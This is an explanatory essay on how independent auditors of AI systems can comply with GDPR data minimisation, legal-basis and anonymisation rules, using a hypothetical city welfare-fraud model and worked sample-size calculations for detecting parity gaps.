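# Independent audits of AI systems under the GDPR: cost, privacy and data minimisation

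## What an independent AI audit is and what the GDPR asks of it

In an independent AI audit, someone who neither built nor runs an AI system examines it to hold its makers or users to account. Outsiders have audited systems for predicting reoffending, selecting patients for extra care and recognising faces, each time comparing how the system treated different groups of people. Such comparisons usually require information about individuals' circumstances, the system's output for them and the groups they belong to. This is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts what anyone may do with it. An auditor therefore has to collect enough data to reach a reliable finding while handling no more personal data than necessary to reach it.

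### Who audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their tie to the auditee, the company or public body whose system is being audited. Internal auditors work for the auditee. External auditors are outsiders whom the auditee hires, under a contract that usually fixes the scope. Third-party auditors, such as journalists, non-profits and regulators, have no such tie. People use these terms differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that some people would call a hired consultant a "third party", while others would deny that the consultant's work is external oversight at all, because the auditee pays for it.

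Who pays for an audit matters more than what the audit is called. A contracted firm neither built nor runs the system, but the audited organisation chose the firm and often controls what the public learns. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, whose control over publication shaped how an audit by the consultancy ORCAA was reported. Internal teams are even more exposed to pressure from their employer. Raji and colleagues also describe how Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

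Regulators have legal powers that journalists and academics lack. The GDPR gives each country's data protection authority broad powers to test compliance, but *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that these authorities may lack the resources for technical audits and typically investigate in other ways. The closest thing to an audit in the GDPR itself is the impact assessment required before high-risk uses of data, which the organisation carries out itself. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires yearly independent audits, but only of very large online platforms and search engines. It does not cover a tax office or a welfare department, where in practice an auditor mostly gets whatever access the organisation chooses to grant.

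### Queries and records

Auditors can use two kinds of evidence, queries and records of past decisions. A query is an input that the auditor gives the system to record its output. An auditor who can send queries but cannot see the system's inner workings has black-box access. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the evidence comes from the system itself and the same test works on any model, even before launch and on hypothetical cases. Auditors cannot learn from black-box access what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Records of past decisions show what happened to actual people.

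In a hypothetical case, a city uses a model to detect welfare fraud. The model scores 60,000 claimants a year and flags about 10% of them (6,000 people) for investigation. About 15% of the claimants (9,000 people) were born outside the EU. An auditor wants to know whether the model flags this group at a rate at least 3 percentage points higher than other claimants. A difference between two groups in how often a system gives a certain result is called a parity gap. Here, a 3-point gap would mean that 270 more people born outside the EU are flagged each year than would be at the other claimants' rate.

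The auditor could invent pairs of claimants, identical except for birthplace, and run them through the model. This would show whether birthplace itself changes the score, without using anyone's personal data. It would not show how large the gap is between the rates at which the model flags the two groups of real claimants, because those groups may also differ in rent, household size or work history, any of which may affect the score. To measure that gap, the auditor needs information about the real population, either last year's decisions or real files run through the model again.

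### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 of the GDPR lists the principles that govern every use of personal data. The controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must follow them. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. An auditor who chooses the audit's question and method is a controller and has a controller's duties.

Purpose limitation requires a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose, fixed by the time the data is collected. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) reports that EU regulators generally consider phrases such as "improving user experience" too vague. "Assessing the fairness of the model" seems little better. "Establishing whether the model flagged claimants born outside the EU at least 3 points more often last year" is specific enough for the other principles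 to be applied.

The principle also restricts reuse. The city collected its files to pay benefits, so copying them for an audit is a further use. The CJEU (the EU's Court of Justice) considered a similar copy in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied about a third of its private customers' data into a test database after a server failure. The court held that such copying is "further processing" and is lawful if compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards. Digi's testing was closely linked to the service its customers had paid for. An outsider's audit is less obviously linked to paying benefits, although Article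 5 treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible, given suitable safeguards.

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The GDPR doesn't define these words. Britain kept the same wording in its own version of the law, and its regulator, the ICO, treats data as adequate if they are sufficient to fulfil the stated purpose, relevant if they have a rational link to it, and limited to what is necessary if the controller holds no more than the purpose needs. According to Biega and Finck, relevance and necessity can only reduce the amount of data, whereas adequacy can require more, for instance when a dataset under-represents a group and so gives inaccurate results for it.

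Storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary for the purpose. Digi broke this rule by forgetting to delete its test database for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian authority fined Digi the equivalent of about €248,000, and the CJEU held that the company's defence that it had kept the data by mistake was irrelevant. Under the principle of accountability, the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance with all of this, so an auditor must delete the city's files on time and be able to show that it did.

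### Where an audit meets these rules

The rules first apply when an audit uses real people's records as inputs. A benefit file might hold a name, an address, a bank account, family details and medical notes. The auditor can ask the city to replace names with codes and keep the key to itself. The records are then pseudonymised, meaning they can be linked to a person only with extra information kept separately, but they are still personal data. Only anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, fall outside the GDPR. Biega and Finck recommend that controllers anonymise or pseudonymise data wherever possible, but warn that perfect anonymisation is hard to achieve.

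To compare groups, the auditor then needs to know who belongs to which. This often requires special-category data, such as ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, whose use Article 9 forbids unless an exception applies. Country of birth is not on the Article 9 list, but it can be a clue to ethnic origin, and Biega and Finck say the boundary of the category is still debated. They also acknowledge that removing sensitive features such as gender can limit anyone's ability to audit fairness. If the city removed birthplace from the model's inputs to make it fair, the auditor must bring the field back to check whether the removal worked.

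The system's outputs also describe people. If the auditor runs 9,000 real files through the model, the audit produces 9,000 new fraud scores, each about an identifiable person and some of them wrong. If those scores reached caseworkers, the audit would harm the people it was meant to protect. The auditor does not need to keep the scores linked to names to answer the audit question.

Finally, an auditor needs logs that prove which inputs went in, when, and what came out, because auditees contest findings. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, disputed an audit of it by the news organisation ProPublica, as did some academics. Keeping such logs supports accountability but is in tension with storage limitation. A sensible compromise is to keep the code, counts and timestamps, and to set a date for destroying the individual rows once the auditee has had time to reply.

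### The dispute over access

Auditees have good reasons to want limits on auditors' access. Someone can steal or forget about any extra copy of a welfare file, and Digi lost control of a database that it kept in-house. Removing names gives little protection if the remaining details single a person out. Auditees also want to protect trade secrets, and they argue that people who learn how a fraud model works will game it. Cen and Alur, who favour more auditing, agree that any access arrangement has to balance interests that include proprietary information, security and privacy.

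Auditors reply that privacy can be a pretext for refusing an audit. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, Zaccour and colleagues write that organisations should not use privacy concerns as an excuse for withholding the data an audit needs. Their longer paper mentions that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare-fraud system. They also warn that an audited organisation can hand over poor data and claim to be transparent while the data hide disparities, and their simulations suggest that this risk is real. They argue that because the data minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate", it forbids both giving too much data and degrading data until they can no longer support a reliable audit.

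The auditors are right about the wording of Article 5. The ICO likewise tells controllers not to process personal data that are insufficient for the intended purpose. But adequacy applies to data that someone is using for a purpose, so it governs the quality of what the city hands over for an audit and does not oblige the city to hand anything over. A right to the data has to come from a statute, a regulator's powers or a contract.

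Auditees are also wrong to cite data protection to keep a model's design confidential, because the GDPR protects the claimants, not the city's commercial or administrative secrets. Zaccour and colleagues point to finance, where audits are routine and auditors work under privileged, secure access. The risk to claimants is a reason to control how an auditor handles their files, but a much weaker reason to refuse the audit.

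### Why there is no fixed limit

Article 5 sets no numerical limit on the queries an auditor may send or the records an auditor may read. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and whoever wants the data must justify the amount. Reading even one real medical note that the auditor has no use for breaches the principle. It has almost no bearing on queries about fictitious claimants, even a million of them, because it applies only to personal data.

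The EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 2022 to a Latvian tax authority that had demanded data on car sales from an online advertising service. According to Wahl (2022), in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, authorities may make such demands, but only for data their specific purpose requires and for no longer a period than strictly necessary. The law firm Eubelius adds, in *Information requested by the tax authorities*, that the authority must be able to justify both the amount of data and the period, and may not request data indiscriminately. An independent auditor can hardly expect looser limits than a public authority with statutory powers.

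Many commentators have doubted that such a principle can work at all in systems that feed on data. Biega and Finck examined the question for personalisation, profiling and decision-making systems, and concluded that it can, with difficulty. Their technical evidence is that many systems could manage with much less. Additional user data bring diminishing returns in search, recommendation and image recognition, and some simulations kept good levels of personalisation even after researchers had randomly shuffled data between user profiles. The obstacles they found lie elsewhere:

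- Engineers have no agreed way to measure "necessary", and little concrete guidance.
- Minimisation can conflict with fairness and accuracy, and Article 5 does not rank its principles.
- Removing a person's data from a trained model is costly.
- Regulators seldom enforce the rules.

The measurement problem should be milder for an audit. A company that collects data to "improve" a service must predict whether each item will help, and improvement has no natural end. An auditor with a fixed question can calculate in advance how many records are needed to answer it. However, Biega and Finck warn that a company could choose an algorithm that needs a lot of data and then use that need to justify collecting more. An auditor could do the same with a needlessly complex statistical method.

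In the welfare case, the auditor must first explain why the audit needs personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, asks whether the purpose could reasonably be met without it. The city could compute four totals itself, counting flagged and unflagged claimants born inside and outside the EU. A good reason for the auditor to want individual rows instead is that an independent audit is supposed to check the city's figures, not accept them. The written purpose should include that reason from the start.

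The auditor must also justify the number of records, because a sample can be too small as well as too large. A sample of 500 claimants would contain only about 75 people born outside the EU. If the true gap were 3 percentage points, the model would flag nine or ten of them, compared with about seven at the other group's rate, and chance could easily produce that difference. The audit would expose 500 people's data without establishing whether the gap was real, so the sample would fail the GDPR's requirement that data be adequate for their purpose. Using all 60,000 records might meet the GDPR's requirements if a sample-size calculation showed that the audit needed them.

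Each field of data also needs a justification. The ICO gives the example of a recruitment agency that asks every applicant about health conditions relevant only to certain manual jobs. For an office worker, the question is irrelevant and excessive. To compare last year's flags, the auditor needs only two fields per claimant, which record whether the model flagged the person and whether the person was born outside the EU. The comparison doesn't require the exact country of birth, name, address or bank account. If the comparison reveals a gap and the auditor wants to know what causes it, rent, household size and work history become relevant, and the auditor can request them with a new justification.

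## Establishing the legal basis for an audit

For an audit to be lawful, a controller must justify each field and have one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. An auditor who uses no personal data needs no legal ground, so the auditor should first determine whether the audit will use any.

### Whether the audit uses personal data

An auditor needs no legal basis for queries about invented claimants, provided the files are entirely made up. If the auditor changes only the birthplace in a real claimant's file, the file still describes that claimant's rent, family and work history. It remains personal data if anyone can recognise the claimant from those details.

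It is harder to tell whether pseudonymised records are personal data. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they are not necessarily personal data for everybody just because somebody holds the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had stepped in at the Spanish bank Banco Popular and asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for it. Each comment carried a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some of the people affected complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB.

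The court held that the same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, provided Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in any other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data did not depend on this, because the duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were personal data in its hands at that point. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), adds that the case has gone back to the General Court, the lower EU court. The judgment concerns the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but courts interpret the principles it shares with the GDPR in the same way.

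In the welfare case, suppose the city exports 60,000 rows, each with the two fields needed to compare last year's flags. If the true gap is 3 percentage points, the smallest of the four combinations (flagged and born outside the EU) contains about 1,130 people. Nobody could tell one of them from another, and the rows contain no more information than four totals would, so they are almost certainly anonymous for the auditor. If the city adds rent, household size, work history and postcode, many rows become unique, and anyone who knows a claimant's circumstances could find that claimant's row. The second condition then fails, even if the auditor never sees the key. In either case, the city's source records remain personal data, and the city should name auditors as recipients in the notice it gives claimants.

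The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has since drafted a test for such cases. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so details may change. Several of its points affect audits directly:

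- A contract in which the auditor promises not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only supplement technical measures.
- An auditor's lack of interest in identifying people should carry little weight, because motives change and accidents happen.
- If the law gives the holder a way to obtain identifying information, that way counts as reasonably likely to be used. A regulator that can order the city to hand over the key may therefore hold personal data where a university would hold anonymous data.
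- If the auditor is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the data become personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the auditor too.

When the city disputes a finding, the auditor may want to send back the coded rows in question, which is an ordinary step in an audit. The city can identify everyone in those rows, so an auditor who expects to send them back should treat them as personal data from the start.

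Totals can also be personal data. The four totals in the welfare case reveal nothing about any individual, but if the auditor broke them down by country of birth and district, one cell might show three claimants, all flagged. A neighbour who knew one of the three would learn that the city had investigated that person for fraud. Subtracting one set of totals from a later one can also reveal whether a claimant was flagged, if that claimant was the only one to join in between.

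The EDPB's separate *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) predate the judgment by eight months and are out of date on this question. According to a summary by the technology-law society SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the guidelines say that data remain personal if the controller "or someone else" can link them back to an individual. After the ruling, that is too broad as a general rule. *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026), from the law blog Inside Privacy, describes a December 2025 event at which 115 participants gave the EDPB their views on the subject. By mid-2026 the EDPB had closed its consultation on the guidelines but had not published a final version.

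Most audits that verify anything will involve some personal data. The auditor wanted rows in order to check the city's figures, but the city could falsify a table of 60,000 anonymous rows as easily as four totals. To check the table, the auditor might pick 200 coded rows at random and compare them with the original files in the city's office. The auditor would then be reading about identified people and would need a legal ground. Preparing one in advance takes little work, whereas an auditor who wrongly treats records as anonymous may use thousands of people's data unlawfully.

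### Controller, joint controller or processor

An auditor acting as a controller needs its own legal basis, while one acting as a processor relies on the controller's and must follow the controller's documented instructions. Regulators determine the role by looking at who actually decides the purpose and the essential features of the method, whatever the contract calls the auditor. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), for example, call for a case-by-case analysis where several organisations take part.

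A processor can hardly be independent in any strong sense. The city could instruct a hired firm to drop the birthplace field, stop the analysis or delete the rows, and the firm would have to comply. The firm could not keep the data to write a critical article. If it continued against instructions, under the GDPR it would become the controller for that further processing and would probably have no legal basis for it.

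City lawyers may still reasonably prefer this arrangement because it keeps one body answerable to claimants, leaves the city in control of security, and avoids having to justify a disclosure to a second controller. It suits a check that the city commissions for its own use. If the results are meant to hold the city to account, the contract should at least give the firm a right to publish its findings and require the city to publish any change to its instructions.

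The auditor's role also affects whether the data are personal. According to the EDPB, a processor must judge this from the controller's position. In one of its examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. In another, a hospital sends an independent institute extracts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The institute chooses its own purposes and methods and never returns the data, so it can judge them from its own position. Coded rows from the city could likewise be personal data for a hired firm but anonymous for an outside auditor, so the more independent auditor may have fewer duties under the GDPR.

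If the city and the auditor decide the question and method together, they are joint controllers. They must agree who informs claimants and who answers their requests, and a claimant can exercise rights against either. Neither can give the other orders, but the city gets a say in how the auditor tests it. The EDPB notes, citing a Court of Justice ruling, that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data. A newspaper that helps set an audit's question and method may therefore share responsibility for the records, even if it leaves them to a university team.

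An auditor who wants to publish should normally be a separate controller. The auditor can ask the city what its database fields mean without letting the city choose which ones to test, and should keep a record of who made each decision. As a separate controller, the auditor has all the duties of a controller, including informing claimants, securing the data and answering for any breach.

### Choosing a ground in Article 6

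Three of the six legal grounds rarely suit an audit: contract, vital interests and consent. Claimants have no contract with the auditor, and nobody's life depends on the result. The auditor would have to ask 60,000 people for consent, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused, which could distort the measured gap. People who rely on the city for their income may also not feel free to refuse.

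**Legal obligation** applies when EU or national law requires the controller to use the data. A contract or a voluntary promise of transparency does not count. The law must also make the particular use necessary. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that the Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors can supply this ground, provided the controller demonstrates that the use of data is necessary and proportionate. The same reasoning should apply to a statutory duty to undergo an audit. No EU law obliges the city to let an outsider audit its model, so this ground is available only if national law creates such a duty.

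The **public task** basis suits bodies with an official function, such as a national audit office, a data protection authority or a public university whose founding law tasks it with research. The task must have a basis in EU or national law. That law doesn't have to mention AI audits, but the audit must be necessary for the task the law describes.

**Legitimate interests** is the usual ground for a non-profit, a private research institute or an audit firm acting as controller. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. According to the EDPB, the controller must meet three conditions: it or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the use of personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence over it.

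If a non-profit audits the welfare model, its interest is in answering the audit question. That interest is lawful and specific, and claimants and taxpayers share it.

To show necessity, the non-profit should explain why it could not answer its question using invented claimants or the city's own totals. Two fields per claimant and a spot check of 200 files would be enough, so a request for complete files would fail the necessity test before anyone weighed the claimants' interests.

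Several facts count against the non-profit in the balancing step. Claimants had to give the city their data to receive benefits, and few of them would expect a private organisation to see it. A leaked fraud flag is damaging even when the investigation found nothing. If birthplace reveals ethnic origin, the auditor also needs an exception under Article 9. In the non-profit's favour, it makes no decision about anyone, produces no new scores and publishes only large totals. It can read the 200 files in the city's office without copying them and set a deletion date for the rows. SCL notes that under the EDPB's draft, pseudonymisation can make this ground easier to rely on. The people whose data it uses also include those an unfair model would harm.

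With those safeguards the audit should pass. It would probably fail if the non-profit copied the 200 files with names and medical notes onto staff laptops, even though its interest would be the same. Claimants have a right to object under either the public-task or the legitimate-interests ground. Because the non-profit cannot tell whose row is whose, the city should collect objections before it exports the data. The city and the non-profit should record how many people they leave out, since many objections from one group could affect the result.

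The city needs its own legal basis for disclosing its records, and this is often weaker than the auditor's. As a public authority acting within its tasks, it cannot rely on the non-profit's legitimate interests. It will usually have to show that national or local law makes supervising its benefit system, or cooperating with outside research, part of its public task. If it cannot, the auditor's balancing test will not make the disclosure lawful, however careful the test is. An auditor should ask the city to state its legal basis in writing before negotiating which data fields it will share.

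### What the research rules add

Article 89 and related provisions of the GDPR relax some rules for scientific research and statistics. Reusing data for these purposes counts as compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, so the city need not assess whether an audit is compatible with paying benefits. Researchers may also keep data longer. They need not notify every person individually if that would take disproportionate effort, and national law may limit some individual rights where exercising them would seriously impair the research. Researchers must still apply safeguards, above all data minimisation, and use data that no longer identify people whenever such data suffice.

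A controller still needs a lawful ground under Article 6. *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, stresses that this requirement is separate from compatibility and that a controller must meet both. *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), by the law firm Pearl Cohen, adds that the ground for the original use must also suit the further use. A city that collected its files under a public task therefore has to determine whether that task extends to the audit.

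Universities, audit firms and non-profits may all qualify as doing scientific research. *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026 cover academic, public-sector and commercial research. According to Pearl Cohen, work that meets all six factors in the draft is presumed to be scientific research. Otherwise, the controller must explain why it should count. A university team that publishes its method and results has a good case, while a firm that writes a confidential compliance report for a client has a weak one. Journalists may instead be able to use the journalism exemptions that Article 85 requires each EU country to create, which vary considerably.

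The rules on statistics may fit a parity audit better, because its result is a pair of rates. However, the GDPR's preamble says that nobody may use the results or the underlying personal data to support decisions about particular people. If the spot check found a claimant the city had wrongly accused, passing on that person's name to correct the mistake would go beyond statistics. An auditor who wants to help such people should include this in the audit's original purpose and find a legal basis for it.

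### Laws that give a right to data

Two EU laws create rights to data for some kinds of audit. They mostly benefit auditors hired by the auditee, regulators and academics.

**Article 37 of the Digital Services Act** requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits at their own expense. The threshold for "very large" is monthly use by 10% of the EU population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The company chooses the auditor and must provide access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold related services to the company in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and the GDPR still applies to personal data.

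The yearly reports now form a substantial public record. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the risk assessments and audits "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library to help people use the reports. Other auditors can consult them, but Article 37 gives those auditors no access to the underlying data.

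**Digital Services Act, Article 40.** This is the route for outside researchers, and it covers the same companies. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, describes its purpose as studying systemic risks in the EU and assessing what platforms do about them. Researchers can use it in two ways:

- *Non-public data* are for vetted researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to send the platform a request. An ordinary audit firm does not qualify.
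- *Publicly accessible data* are also open to researchers at non-profits who meet the remaining conditions, without the full vetting procedure.

Applicants must show that they need the data they request and can protect any personal data included. The European Commission's delegated act of 2025, a set of detailed rules, opened the vetted route in practice on 29 October 2025. It sets out the application procedure and lets the regulator impose conditions such as a secure environment for analysis. The regulator's request puts the platform under a legal obligation to provide access, but the researchers still need their own legal basis, usually public task or legitimate interests.

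*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in which Article 40 came across as helpful but imperfect. Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. An auditor who receives only such figures cannot check how the platform calculated them. The EDPB's final guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, adopted in September 2026, have sections on advertising, recommender systems and minors but none on Article 37 or 40.

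Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law) can obtain the provider's documentation for a high-risk AI system and the data used to train, validate and test it. They can obtain source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city's fraud model probably fits that description, although the city might argue that a flag only starts an investigation.

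**Article 77 of the AI Act** lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documentation that the Act requires when their work depends on it. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken fundamental-rights law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body could use this power to investigate the gap in the welfare case.

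Both articles come with confidentiality duties, and neither displaces the GDPR. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, subject to Article 4a, on using sensitive data to detect bias, and Article 59, on supervised test environments known as sandboxes. Article 74 specifically mentions development data. The city's records of last year's decisions are a different kind of data, so an authority that wanted them would have to use its general powers of investigation.

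Neither power has a track record with systems like the city's. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and older systems may have longer. Until the duties apply, much of the documentation that authorities could request need not exist. Private auditors gain no access under either article, but anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A non-profit that finds a gap with invented claimants could use that result to persuade an authority to look at the real records. (The Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models is separate.)

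### Pending changes to the GDPR

The amendments to the AI Act are already law, but the wider Digital Omnibus, a separate package that would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the proposal included a new definition of personal data, under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. This would have made it easier for auditors to treat coded records as anonymous, and just as easy for companies to treat everyone's data that way. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this change.

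The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation. If that position prevails, auditors will still have to ask who can identify the people in the data, as the Court of Justice did in the SRB case. The Council and the European Parliament can begin talks only once Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when White reported on 22 October. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, in *Data Privacy Ranking*, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. Some audits depend on people's requests for their own data, which the Commission also proposed to limit.

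Another part of the Council's text could affect the choice of legal ground. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb, which opposes the proposed Article 88bis, reads it as presuming an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI". White reports that the member states also added clarifications about safeguards. If the article is adopted, an auditor might argue that testing a model falls within this wording, but the companies that build and sell models could make the same argument for far larger collections of data. The current GDPR contains no such presumption, so a non-profit auditing the city must complete and document all three steps of the legitimate-interests test.

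## Calculating how many queries or records an audit needs

To comply with data minimisation, an auditor has to identify the minimum amount of data that fulfils the purpose, as *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) puts it. The auditor can find that minimum with a sample-size calculation, a routine step in planning clinical trials. The auditor chooses the smallest gap the audit must be able to detect and the acceptable risk of error, then uses them to calculate the number of records needed.

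In the welfare case, the auditor can take all 60,000 rows of the anonymous two-field table, so the calculation hardly matters there. It becomes important if the auditor runs real files through the model again instead of relying on the city's list of past flags. Each query then contains a person's rent, household and work history, and the auditor must explain why the audit needs 3,540 such files rather than 500 or 60,000.

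### False alarms, missed gaps and power

An auditor who works from a sample may report a gap even though the model flags both groups at the same rate. This false alarm occurs when the sample happens to contain unusually many flagged people from one group. The auditor may also miss a real gap because the sample doesn't show it clearly enough. Statistical power is the chance that an audit detects a gap of a given size if it exists, so an audit with 80% power misses such a gap one time in five.

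*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power as example values. These are conventions that the GDPR does not mention. An auditor who thinks a missed gap would be especially harmful can choose 90% power, but has to justify the extra files this requires.

### The formula

To compare two rates with equal numbers from each group, the auditor needs:

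n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates the auditor expects in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much a yes-or-no result varies from person to person. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of records needed.

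If the model flags 10% of other claimants and 13% of those born outside the EU, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131), or about 1.59. Dividing by 0.03² (0.0009) gives about 1,770 people per group. The table shows how the number changes with the size of the gap.

| Gap to detect | Per group, equal groups | Total, equal groups | Total, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (10% and 15%) | 680 | 1,360 | 3,000 |
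| 3 points (10% and 13%) | 1,770 | 3,540 | 7,500 |
| 1.5 points (10% and 11.5%) | 6,700 | 13,400 | 27,300 |

Detecting the 3-point gap with 90% power would require about 2,370 people per group. The sample size also depends on the expected rates. If the model flagged 20% of one group and 23% of the other, the auditor would need about 2,940 people per group for 80% power. Singh and colleagues suggest taking these rates from earlier audits, the model's training data or a small pilot study. In the welfare case, the city already knows that it flags about 10% of claimants.

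A sample of this size can show that a gap exists, but usually not that it is at least 3 points. If the auditor finds rates of exactly 10% and 13%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. Singh and colleagues handle this by subtracting a tolerated gap from the expected one in the formula's denominator. Proving that the gap exceeds 3 points would take about 4,260 people per group if the true gap were 5 points, and no sample could prove it if the true gap were exactly 3. The auditor therefore has to decide whether 3 points is the smallest gap the audit should reliably detect (the basis for the figures in the table) or the largest gap the city is allowed to have.

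The formula also assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the population, so Singh and colleagues leave out the usual correction for small populations. But 1,770 people are a fifth of the 9,000 claimants born outside the EU. If the audit's purpose covers only last year's claimants, the correction reduces the sample needed per group from 1,770 to about 1,570 for a 3-point gap, and from 6,700 to about 4,600 for a 1.5-point gap. A data protection officer could fairly insist on it in that case, but an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about how the model treats future claimants can't use it.

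### Equal groups or a random draw

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes measuring an audit's needs by the number of records from each group, because a large total is little help if one group is tiny. A random draw of 7,500 claimants would contain only about 1,125 people born outside the EU. The other 6,375 files partly make up for that shortage, but inefficiently. An auditor who draws 1,770 from each group needs fewer than half as many files. Singh and colleagues point out that the best split depends on how much results vary within each group, so it may not be equal. Here, the best split would save only about ten files compared with an equal one.

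Drawing equal groups requires knowing everyone's group beforehand. The city has birthplace on file, so it can make two lists and select from them using random numbers supplied by the auditor, which prevents it from choosing convenient cases. If the city does not record ethnicity, it would have to ask 60,000 people a sensitive question to spare about 4,000 of them from having their files used. With a random draw, it would need to ask only 7,500.

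Sampling equal groups also places more of the burden on claimants born outside the EU. The auditor would use the files of about 20% of them but only 3.5% of other claimants, whereas a random draw takes 12.5% of both. Equal groups are easier to defend when the city already holds the information, since they halve the total number of files used. But the auditor should admit in the justification that the audit uses more files from the group it is meant to protect than a random draw would.

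### How many files to check by hand

An auditor who takes the anonymous table instead still has to check some rows against the original files, and the number needed depends on how the table might have been falsified. The city could hide a 3-point gap completely by changing only about 270 of 60,000 rows from "flagged" to "not flagged". An auditor who picked 200 rows at random from the whole table would have a 40% chance of finding none of the changed rows.

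All the changed rows would describe people born outside the EU, so the auditor should check rows from that group. If the city instead falsified some flagged people's birthplace, those rows would be among the flagged claimants listed as born in the EU. Checking 100 rows from each group would give the auditor at least a 95% chance of finding either kind of falsification. This check is much stronger and still requires 200 files in total.

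### Subgroups

Discrimination may affect people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women born outside the EU. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups in a European example that combines nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities or localities and four other characteristics, not including age. If the city's 60,000 claimants were spread evenly across these subgroups, each would have about 23 people.

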